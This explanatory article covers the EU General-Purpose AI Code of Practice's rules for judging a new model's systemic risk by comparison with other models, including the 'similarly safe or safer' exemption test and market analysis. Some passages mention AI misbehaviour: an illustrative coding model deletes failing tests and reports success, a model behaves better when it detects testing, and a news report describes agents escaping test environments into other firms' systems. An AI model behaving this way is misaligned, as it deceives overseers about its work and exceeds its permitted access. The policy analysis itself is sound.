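# Using other providers' models and market analyses as evidence of the risks of a new general-purpose AI model

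## What it means to judge one AI model by others

A company about to release an AI model can test that model. It can also look at how models already in use scored on the same tests, what their developers reported about them, what went wrong after release, and who can buy or download them. Comparative evidence is information about other models that helps someone judge the risk of the model being assessed.

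In the European Union, this evidence carries legal weight. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to consider other models when they assess a new one. They are exempt from some duties if the new model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe. But two models with the same score can differ in architecture, safeguards and how much their developers disclose, so it is important to know when a finding about one model supports a conclusion about another.

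### The models and the duties

The Code rests on the EU's AI Act, which has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The stricter duties apply only to models that carry systemic risk. Under the law's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

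This definition already involves a comparison, because high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 3(64), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Because that is hard to establish case by case, a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this class.

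Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to using the comparison as a basis for the law. They argue that large-scale manipulation or discrimination can come from many models, including ones well behind the frontier, and that research on systemic risk in finance looks more at how parts of a system interact than at the properties of any single part. The compute threshold has a different problem. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the threshold, and they warned that hundreds of models may pass it within a few years. If so, many of the models under these duties will be weaker than others already on sale, and providers of weaker models have the most reason to argue by comparison.

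Under Article 55 the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

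None of the four obligations refers to other models. The comparison between models comes from the Code, which a provider can follow as one way to show that it has met the obligations. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

### The Code and its signatories

The Code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models. The rules on comparison are in the third, on safety and security, which concerns only providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text of that chapter.

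In September 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, having announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance". This is slightly weaker than the "presumption of conformity" that CSET said a signature gives, which the article attaches to harmonised standards.

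The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For models that were on the market before the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, but the power to fine model providers took effect on schedule (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

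So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. As of October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. On 6 November (the date given in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*), it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and entered other companies' systems. Three days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that formal investigations were possible. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic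 sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A rival company receives no incident reports, so it will usually know less than the Commission.

### Four properties and four risks

For example, a firm sells a model as a programming assistant. The model can find an unknown flaw in a web server and write code that exploits it. This is a capability, something the model can do. When a user asks it to fix a failing test, it often deletes the test and reports success. This is a propensity, something it tends to do. The customer has connected the model to a command line and to the internet. This access is an affordance, and it determines what the model can use its capabilities on. A filter that blocks requests for attack code before the model receives them is a safeguard, which the Code calls a safety mitigation.

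The Code lists skill at using tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, a distinction that is easy to miss. Two customers can therefore use the same programming assistant at very different levels of risk if only one has connected it to a production server. Switching off the filter also changes the risk without changing the capability. A test score usually measures one of these properties under a single configuration of the others.

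Every signatory with a model of this class must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, above all where a model makes such weapons markedly easier to obtain or more destructive;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
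- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who take high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights or public health. Under the Code, signatories compare the safety of models separately for each risk. An older model may be a fair comparison for cyber offence but a useless one for manipulation, for example if only the newer model can hold a spoken conversation.

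### System cards and Model Reports

Most of what developers write about their models' risks appears in two kinds of document. One is the system card, which the developer publishes at or around release. It describes the tests, the risks and the safeguards, and the developer largely decides how much detail to include.

The Code specifies what a signatory must include in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. The signatory must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version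 first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what the AI Office receives. The public sees a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, a limit CSET criticised for leaving little room for outside scrutiny.

Comparing two companies' models is difficult because neither company can read the document about the other's model that would best support the comparison.

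### Four invented models

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code is about to release a model, N. Training took more than 10^25 operations, so the duties apply. The provider changed the architecture so that N could do the work of its earlier model, P, at lower cost. N can also browse the web and run code, which P cannot. Two models from other companies compete with N: W, whose parameters anyone can download, and C, which customers can reach only through its maker's servers.

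| Model | Maker and release | What N's provider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| N | Own model, not yet released; access through the provider's servers, with refusal training and an output filter | Everything, except how the public will use it |
| P | Own model, on the EU market since spring 2025; same form of access, refusal training only | Everything, including more than a year of usage and incident records |
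| W | Another company, not a signatory; open-weight | The parameters and a short technical paper; little about training data or about what users do with their copies |
| C | Another company, a signatory; closed | Answers to paid queries, a system card and press reports |

The provider knows P best, but P lacks N's tools and has a different architecture. The provider can run almost any test on W's parameters, but W's maker cannot see or stop most of what happens to the copies. C may be closest to N as a product, but N's provider can check the least about it. Each model has a different weakness as a comparison, so none of the three can serve every purpose.

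It also matters which version of N a claim is about, because when the Code compares models to lower a duty, "model" means a single version. N with its output filter and N without it are two versions, so a claim about one does not cover the other.

### What counts as a similar model

The Code defines a "similar model" as one "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", based on the public or private information available to the signatory. Such a model may or may not carry systemic risk itself.

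The word "assumed" sets a low bar and, whether or not this was intended, makes the answer depend on what the provider knows. N's provider may class C as similar based on a system card and some paid queries. Another company with inside knowledge of C could reasonably decide that it is not similar, and both would be applying the definition correctly.

The definition does not cover safeguards, so C and N can be similar models even if C runs behind strict filters and N behind a single weak one. This is sensible when the provider is looking for warnings, since a dangerous ability found in C is worth looking for in N whatever filters either has. But it can mislead the provider when the evidence is reassuring, because a year without serious misuse of C may be due to filters that N does not have.

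The definition does not clearly settle whether W is similar to N. The Code lists a model's "release and distribution strategies" under the heading "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", without separating the affordances from the other sources. It also gives initially withholding a model's parameters as an example of a safety mitigation. If open release is an affordance, W differs materially from N and may not be similar, but if it is only the absence of a safeguard, W can be as similar to N as C is. For a provider looking for warnings, the more cautious reading is to count W as similar.

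### Three uses of comparison

The simplest use is to rank a model against others. N's provider wants to know whether N is better than C at programming, or whether W already offers the same abilities for free. The Code lists market analyses among the methods for gathering such background. Such a ranking can be accurate without showing that N is safe to release, because it doesn't establish that C or W was safe to release.

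Findings and warnings about other models can also inform the assessment of N. When a signatory lists the risks that N might pose, it must take into account relevant information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses (serious incidents that could have happened but did not). An incident with a similar model can require the signatory to reassess its written safety framework or update N's Model Report. If customers already run a similar model inside software, and the signatory cannot rule out the same use of N, it must test N in an equivalent setting.

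Relying on another model's results is more dangerous when they are wrongly reassuring than when they are wrongly alarming. Suppose C's system card reports that C behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. N's provider can check N for the same behavior, and if N doesn't show it, the provider has lost some testing time. But suppose the card reports that C gives little help with biological weapons, and N's provider tests N less thoroughly as a result. If N differs from C, it could go on sale with a dangerous ability that the provider missed. The Code requires each signatory to evaluate its own model for every systemic risk it has identified, whatever others have found.

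Comparison with another model has its most direct legal effect when it excuses the provider from a duty. For this, the provider must show that N is a "similarly safe or safer model" compared with a safe reference model, and not merely a similar one. A safe reference model is roughly one that the provider has visibility into and has no good reason to think unacceptably risky. If N passes for a given risk, the provider need not have independent external evaluators test it for that risk, or give outside researchers free access for that purpose after release. If N passes for every risk the provider has identified, the provider also need not update the Model Report every six months. A model with this status needs no published summary of its Model Report. The provider must still assess N and send the AI Office a full report, including its reasons for relying on the comparison.

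Under a separate exemption, a signatory need not apply the Code's security commitment, which protects a model's parameters from theft, if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Presumably this is because a thief would gain little by stealing N when W is free. The exemption depends only on capabilities, so N's provider could qualify because of W even if W had never met the conditions for a safe reference model.

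## The Code's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The test for a similarly safe or safer model is in Appendix 2 of the Code's safety chapter. N's provider picks an existing model, shows that it qualifies as a safe reference model, and then compares N with it. The provider does this separately for each systemic risk and can use a different reference model for each.

The provider carries out the test itself and does not need the AI Office's approval before relying on the result. A model "may be considered" similarly safe or safer if the conditions in Appendix 2 hold, and these depend on what the provider foresees, knows and has reasonable grounds to believe. This is a looser standard than proof, although the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

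### What counts as a safe reference model

A model can serve as the reference for a given risk on these conditions:

- it went on the EU market before the publication of the chapter, which was on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk process, with the finding that its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report;
- the signatory has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as relevant architectural details, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards;
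- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

In the full process, the maker identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The AI Office must have received the report but need not have agreed with the maker's decision.

In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so the date condition applies to each version separately. The spring 2025 version of P meets it, but on a strict reading, a version retrained that autumn does not and would need its own assessment and report. Under the AI Act, "placing on the market" means first supply in the EU, so a model sold only in the United States before July 2025 would not meet the date condition either.

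Appendix 2 gives no examples of reasonable grounds for concern. Other parts of the Code give examples of events that reopen a risk assessment, including serious incidents, near misses, safeguards that have become less effective, and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. These would presumably also count as reasonable grounds for concern.

### How the new model must compare

Once it has a reference, N's provider must be able to say the following about N:

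- after identifying N's risks, it does not reasonably foresee any risk scenario that differs materially from those of the reference;
- N scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, both of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk;
- it knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and it has no other reasonable grounds to think N materially riskier.

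A risk scenario describes how harm could come about, such as a person with little training using the model to break into a hospital's network. The provider must write scenarios for every risk it has identified, whether or not it wants an exemption. It chooses how many to write and in how much detail, as long as the choice is appropriate. This choice can decide the result of the comparison. If a single scenario covers all help with hacking, N's ability to browse the web and run code may not seem to change that scenario. But if the provider writes separate scenarios for advising a human hacker and for attacking a network unaided, N has a scenario that P lacks.

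The benchmark condition covers general ability as well as the risk in question. A model that is much better than its reference at mathematics and programming but no better at virology fails the condition, even when the risk being assessed is biological weapons. This seems sensible, since general ability may help with steps that a virology test leaves out. It also means that a company can rarely use the exemption for its strongest model yet. The natural candidate is a smaller or cheaper model released after a stronger one.

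The provider may disregard minor gains in capability over the reference model if they do not materially increase the risk. Suppose P solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks and N solves 42. The provider could attribute the difference to measurement error or accept it as a real but minor gain. If N becomes the reference for later models, gains of this size can add up.

The Code does not define "light-weight", but it requires the provider to run these benchmarks under the same measure as its other evaluations, which applies the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation. A provider's quick checks during development are exempt from those standards, but these benchmarks apparently are not. The standards should also apply to the reference model's scores. P's scores from spring 2025 predate the standards, so the provider would probably have to test P again.

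There may be no suitable benchmark for harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests frontier models, suggests several benchmarks each for cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. For manipulation, it offers two studies of how persuasive AI-written text is. Both measured human readers' reactions, which is slower and more expensive than running an automated test. The template also warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

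The Code does not settle whether N can meet this condition for manipulation when its provider has no usable manipulation benchmark. The better reading is that it cannot until someone has measured it, because the exemption depends on the scores. A provider might argue instead that N meets the condition automatically, since it has no scores that could be too high.

The remaining condition, on known differences, depends on how thoroughly the provider has investigated both models. A provider that has never measured how often P deletes failing tests does not "know" that N does it more often. The provider's other duties limit this problem for N, because they require it to evaluate N's relevant propensities anyway. They limit it much less for a reference model from another company.

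This condition omits affordances, although they are on the list of what the signatory must be able to see in the reference model. Read literally, it could allow a provider to connect N to the web and still report no difference in "capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations". The provider would then have to deal with web access under the scenario condition, or as another reasonable ground for thinking N riskier. METR's template closes this gap by adding differences in architecture and deployment to these three, which is a sensible precaution, though the Code's text does not spell it out.

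### The safety margin and the loss of a reference

The provider must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when it judges the scores, the known differences and its visibility into the reference model. Appendix 2 lists measurement errors and a lack of information about the reference model as examples of sources of uncertainty. It gives no figure or formula for the margin.

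The less N's provider knows about the reference, the further below it N should have to score. If P and N come from the same company, and the same team tested both with the same tools, a small margin may be enough. If the reference is a rival's model and the scores come from the rival's system card, the provider can't rule out that the rival tested its model more thoroughly. The margin might then have to be so wide that only a much weaker N would pass.

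A reference can also lose its status. Suppose N has passed the test for cyber offence with P as its reference, and researchers then publish a method that reliably defeats P's refusal training. If P's risk is no longer acceptable, N's provider has six months to find another reference against which N passes. Otherwise, it must treat N as subject to all the Code's commitments and complete every step it skipped or reduced.

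N apparently keeps its exemptions during those six months, but other duties can apply sooner. The Code's definition of "similar model" includes safe reference models, so a serious incident with P is one reason to update N's Model Report within a reasonable time. If the same attack works on N and makes its risk unacceptable, the provider must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing N.

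### What passing excuses

The exemptions are scattered across the chapter, and their conditions differ.

| Duty | When a similarly safe or safer model is exempt |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model during the full risk assessment | For each risk on which it passes |
| Give independent external evaluators free access after release | For each risk on which it passes |
| Send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months | Only if it passes for every risk the provider has identified |
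| Publish a summary of the Model Report, where otherwise necessary | If it is similarly safe or safer; the text does not specify for how many risks |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where otherwise necessary | Only if all of the signatory's models are similarly safe or safer |

The exemption from external testing before release is probably the most valuable to providers. External evaluators need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. An exempt provider would save about a month and the cost of the testing, and would avoid the chance of an unwelcome finding from the evaluators.

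Otherwise, a provider may skip external testing only if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search. It must then count the missing tests as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 does not require this of a provider that relies on a safe reference model. Instead, the safety margin in the comparison has to cover the uncertainty. The quality of the comparison therefore matters more, because no outsider has to check it before release.

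After release, the provider would normally give external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering), and a matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators if the evaluators follow certain rules. If N passes the test for cyber offence, the provider doesn't have to give anyone this access for cyber research. Researchers can still test N as ordinary customers, but they would find it harder to learn what N can do without its filter.

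The exemption from six-monthly updates has a limited effect. Even without it, the duty applies only to models that are among the signatory's most capable on the market, and it lapses if the model has not changed since the last report or if a more capable one will follow in less than a month. An exempt signatory must still update the report when there are reasonable grounds to think that its safety justification has been seriously weakened.

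The exemption for published summaries of Model Reports is unclear about whether a model must be similarly safe for every systemic risk or only one. A model is similarly safe only "with regard to a systemic risk", but the clause on summaries does not specify a risk. A provider could therefore argue that passing for one risk is enough, since the drafters wrote "for each identified systemic risk" in the clause on six-monthly updates but not in this one.

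The opposing argument is stronger. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. Letting N's provider stop publishing about cyber offence because N is harmless when used for propaganda would defeat that aim. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* repeats the exemption but does not resolve this point.

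### What remains due

N's provider must still assess N, put safeguards in place, monitor N after release, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify how the reference meets each condition for a safe reference model, and how N meets each condition for a similarly safe or safer one. If no external evaluator took part, the report must also explain why the exemption applied. For each risk, the provider would have to set out the scenarios, scores, known differences and margin, because stating that N is "comparable to P" would not be enough.

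One passage in Appendix 2 suggests that a provider may also do less internal work, as it refers to "exemptions and/or reductions" and to "reduced parts" of the full risk process. But apart from the exemptions above, the chapter contains no specific reduction for a similarly safe model. It sets out only a general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that signatories need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A cautious provider would use this principle to avoid repeating work, for example by reusing a risk model that it built for P, but not to skip testing N.

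### Which of P, W and C could be the reference

Some of the answers below follow from the text and others are interpretation.

| Model | Date, or assessment and report | Visibility | Other grounds for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Met by date, for the version on the market before 10 July 2025 | Automatic, because the signatory developed P | The provider can check its own usage and incident records |
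| W | Met if W reached the EU market before that date; otherwise probably not | Not automatic; the parameters are public but much else is missing | Hard to judge, because nobody monitors the copies |
| C | Met by date, or once C's maker has completed the process and the AI Office has the report | Not automatic; the provider has no parameters | The provider can use queries, the system card and press reports |

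P qualifies most easily, and unless the records give cause for concern, the provider can use it for all four of the risks that every signatory must assess. N probably still fails for cyber offence and loss of control, because its ability to run code and act on the web creates scenarios that P doesn't have. For biological weapons, the provider could argue that a person using P next to an ordinary browser already has everything that N offers, but it would have to support this with tests, since N may combine searching and reasoning in ways that a novice couldn't.

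N has a better chance of passing the test for manipulation, though the lack of benchmarks could still be an obstacle. But N is cheaper to run, and the Code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk, so the provider would need to consider whether the lower price makes a large influence campaign more likely. If N fails the test for even one identified risk, the provider must still make the six-monthly updates.

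The provider could instead compare P with a version of N that has no tools, since the Code treats versions with different tools as separate. That version might pass the test for every risk, but the result would not cover the version with tools, and the post-release access duty concerns the most capable version on the market. The provider would gain a full exemption only if it sold N without tools, its main new feature.

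A signatory automatically has sufficient visibility into a model if it has all the information it would need to complete the full risk process on that model, "including the model parameters". W's public parameters are not enough by themselves to meet this condition. A Model Report must also describe how the developer trained the model and on what data, and W's short technical paper reveals little about its training data. Not knowing what users do with their copies may matter less, because W's maker does not know that either.

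A model would come much closer to meeting the test if its developer published its parameters, training data, code and test results, because anyone could then have full visibility into it. But if the model came out after 10 July 2025, the AI Office would still need to have received a Model Report on it. W's maker has not signed the Code and has probably not sent one. It is unclear whether N's provider could assess W and file a report instead. Appendix 2 requires W to have completed the process and does not specify who must carry it out, but it seems unlikely that the drafters had this in mind.

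C's maker is a signatory, so the AI Office should have a report on C if it came out after the duties began. If C is older, the date condition covers it. But N's provider has neither the report nor C's parameters, so it does not automatically have "sufficient visibility", though it could still claim to have it. The text gives that claim some support. It lists two cases in which visibility is automatic and does not rule out visibility in other cases. It also requires the safety margin to allow for "a lack of information about the reference model", which suggests that a reference model need not be fully known.

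The claim would still be weak, because N's provider would have to know C's safeguards well enough to say that N's are no worse, and C's maker has good reasons not to explain them. On a cautious reading, the provider can use C as evidence of risks but not as grounds for being excused from a duty. Only an agreement that gives N's provider C's parameters and test records would clearly change this. The Code's recitals encourage agreements to share safety information with licensees and with firms that modify or build on a model, but rivals have less to gain from such agreements.

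In practice, the visibility condition favours established companies. A firm that has sold models for years can use its own earlier models as references, and it automatically has visibility into them. A newcomer has no earlier models, so it must either find another company's model that it has visibility into or complete the full process, even if its model is much weaker than its competitors' models.

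### Older models without an assessment

Under the date condition, P can be a safe reference model even if nobody has ever assessed its systemic risks. Without some rule of this kind, there would have been no reference models until the first reports arrived, because no model could have been through the new process when the Commission published the chapter. Another argument for such a rule is that if P is already available, a model that can do no more than P may add little risk.

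But being on the market does not show that a model is safe. Selling P in spring 2025 required no assessment under the Code, and enforcement of the law itself for such models starts only in 2027. The argument from marginal risk is also weaker if the provider is about to withdraw P, or if N will reach many more people than P.

For P, the test depends almost entirely on the absence of reasonable grounds for concern. This rewards ignorance to some degree, because a provider that tests whether P helps with biological weapons and finds a problem may lose P as its reference model, while a provider that never tests for this has no worrying results.

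The duty to evaluate N makes up for some of this. If N gives dangerous biological advice when the provider tests it and scores the same as P, that is evidence about P too, and the provider would find it hard to maintain that it has no reasonable grounds to doubt P. The provider must also use evidence about N to decide whether N's risks are acceptable, whatever P's status. The main loss is external evaluation, which might have found risks that the provider's own tests missed.

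The clause can admit advanced models as well as weak ones. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market, and all three meet the date condition. According to METR, Anthropic had taken a precautionary approach with Claude Opus 4 because the model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk.

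If Anthropic used that model as a reference for biological weapons, equal scores would not be enough to show that a new model was similarly safe, because the older model's safety depended on its safeguards. A new model with the same knowledge and weaker filters would be riskier. The condition on known differences covers this case, since it mentions safeguards. Another company using the same model as its reference would have to judge those safeguards from outside.

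### The exemption from security duties

Commitment 6, the Code's security commitment, has a separate exemption for models inferior to one that anyone can download, and this exemption is much easier to use than Appendix 2. The provider doesn't need benchmark scores, a safety margin, visibility into the open-weight model, or a replacement reference model if circumstances change. The Code also doesn't require a specific justification for the exemption in the Model Report, though the provider must keep a record of key risk management decisions. The exemption is stricter in one respect, because N must be inferior to W, while equal scores are enough under Appendix 2.

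The word "inferior" is hard to apply when models are good at different things. Suppose W is better than N at programming and general reasoning, but N is better at virology. If the provider judges overall ability, N is exempt, even though a thief who wanted help with a pathogen would still gain by stealing it. Exempting N only if W is at least as good in every capability that matters for systemic risk, and better in some, would fit the purpose of the commitment better, but the text does not include this condition.

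The security measures also address dangers other than theft. They include background checks on staff with access to unreleased parameters, checks of training data for tampering, and isolation that keeps a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. An employee who secretly corrupted N's training could harm every customer who uses it, and the free availability of W would not protect them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for any model with systemic risk, with no exception for weaker ones. A company that uses the full exemption can point to the Code, but it leaves its customers exposed to attacks other than theft.

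The exemption also widens as developers release stronger open-weight models, because more closed models become inferior to them and the wording does not limit the exemption to models that were inferior at launch. METR's template restates the rule but requires the open-weight model to be "available on the market", while the Code requires only that it be publicly available for download.

### From derived models to similar models

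The third draft of the Code already contained the idea behind Appendix 2. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the draft appeared on 11 March 2025 and comments were due by 30 March. The draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, compared with ten in the final chapter.

At that stage the concept seems to have concerned derived models, which a developer makes from an earlier model. An older version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which follows the third draft of the Code, has a section titled "Safely derived models". The August 2025 version, written after the final Code came out, has a section on "Similarly safe or safer models" instead.

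If the clause developed that way, the change is significant. A derived model shares its origin with the earlier model, and often much of its training. Models can have similar scores and scenarios without a common origin, so the final wording allows comparisons with W and C, at least in principle. The automatic visibility into a signatory's own models may be a remnant of the earlier idea.

In its commentary *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, welcomed the draft's measure on derived models because it avoided duplicated effort. But the company thought that the draft discouraged developers from sharing evaluations and related research data, and that the draft's promises of proportionate treatment mostly referred to the size of the risk, not the size of the developer.

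Both complaints are relevant to the current Appendix 2. Small developers are the least likely to have references of their own, so they depend most on published data about other developers' models. Shared evaluation results would make those models easier to use as references. The final Code's recitals mention the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but the chapter doesn't require anyone to publish the results that a competitor would need.

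Industry also wanted less external testing in general. One submission on the drafts argued that the Code should encourage external assessment rather than require it, because there were few qualified assessors and the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. The final text keeps the requirement but exempts similarly safe models and providers that can't find an evaluator.

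Civil society groups were more concerned with the list of risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the draft left out fundamental-rights risks that the AI Act itself recognises and made privacy optional. N has to be similarly safe only for the risks its provider has identified, so a provider with a shorter list has fewer comparisons to pass before the six-monthly updates lapse. In the final Code, only the four specified risks are always on that list.

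### How company frameworks can use the test

METR wrote its template from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and warns that the document may not fully comply with the Code. The section on similarly safe models follows Appendix 2 closely on the conditions, the safety margin and the six-month period, but less closely on what a developer may do once a model qualifies. The imaginary developer may run "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that a model remains within established bounds, reduce external evaluation and post-market monitoring, and simplify its reporting.

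Some of what the template allows goes beyond the exemptions listed in the Code. The Code clearly allows less external evaluation and lets developers withhold access from outside researchers after release. Lighter internal evaluations have no clear basis in the text, unless the vague reference to "reductions" and the principle of proportionality allow them. Under the template, the developer still assesses in full every risk for which the model is not similarly safe, keeps watching for unexpected behaviour, and revises its decision when new information emerges. But a company that copied the section word for word would need to explain to the AI Office why its own tests of N were lighter than the Code's standard. A November revision by METR (2025) keeps the exemption from external evaluation.

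METR has a separate template with a different test for companies well behind the frontier. Under this test, a developer considers its model safe with respect to catastrophic risk if the model's general capabilities are below the early 2024 frontier and it scores substantially lower than both the frontier models of that time and human experts on low-cost benchmarks of dangerous capabilities.

The template compares the model with a fixed level of ability, which does not rise when the company releases a new model. The model must also score well below that level, whereas an equal score is enough under Appendix 2. Fewer models can pass this more cautious test, and a date such as early 2024, which the template gives only as an example, needs its own justification. The approach may still be more useful for a newcomer without an earlier model, although it would not earn any exemption under the Code.

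Outsiders will find it difficult to see how signatories use Appendix 2. The written justification goes in the Model Report, which is confidential, and the Code does not list the test among the required contents of a company's safety framework. The public would most likely learn that a company had relied on a comparison from the published summary, but a similarly safe or safer model doesn't need a published summary. A customer who notices that N had no external evaluation therefore can't tell whether N passed the test by comparison with P or whether the provider failed to find an evaluator. The AI Office can tell, because the provider must give it the reason in writing.

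## Market analysis: finding where a model stands

To make the comparisons in Appendix 2, N's provider needs a market analysis that shows which other models exist and how N ranks among them. It needs this analysis even if N has no chance of an exemption, because the results also help it decide which risks to look for and which tests to run, and estimate how likely each kind of harm is.

### Where the Code calls for it

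Under Measure 3.1 of the safety chapter, signatories gather "model-independent information" about each systemic risk. Its examples of suitable methods include literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews and market analyses "focused on capabilities of other models available on the market". A provider may choose other methods and decide how far to search, as long as the effort is appropriate for the risk.

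The term "model-independent" fits a market analysis badly. The glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines it as information "not tied to a specific model" that can inform the assessment of several models. But every entry in a market analysis concerns a specific model, such as C's test score or W's price. The definition could be read as excluding only information about the model under assessment. Alternatively, only the overall picture could count as model-independent, for example how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

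If only the overall picture counts, the provider must consider a single finding about C only if C is a "similar model", because the Code separately requires signatories to use relevant information about similar models. If the definition excludes only information about N, the provider must consider relevant findings about any model on the market. This broader reading fits the measure better, since its example mentions the capabilities of other models without requiring those models to be similar. Under this reading, N's provider can't ignore W's hacking skills on the ground that open release makes W a different kind of model.

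### How the AI Act ranks models

A model's place in the market also affects whether the stricter duties apply, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk.

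The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow N's provider to argue that N is less capable than the most advanced models, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects benchmark results, actual or forecast, and strongly advises providers to add details such as architecture, number of parameters and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the argument has a better chance for a model just above the threshold than for one far above it.

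The Commission treats the most advanced level as changing over time, and it compares a model with the leading models at the time of notification. This timing can work against the provider, because companies plan their computing budgets before training begins and must notify the Commission once the planned amount exceeds the threshold. If N's provider notifies in January and releases N in December, it apparently has to compare N's expected abilities with the best models of January, even if newer models far surpass N by December.

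N's output filter would not help with this argument. The Commission does not accept that safeguards added by the provider take a capable model out of the class, although the provider can count them later towards its duty to reduce risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

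Few people have a routine method for such a ranking. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, suggests running every model on the same small set of tests, including graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. It weights the tests using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its weighted total reached that of a reference model. The proposal uses GPT-4o as an example and leaves the real choice to the regulator. To save effort, it drops models early if they do badly on individual tests.

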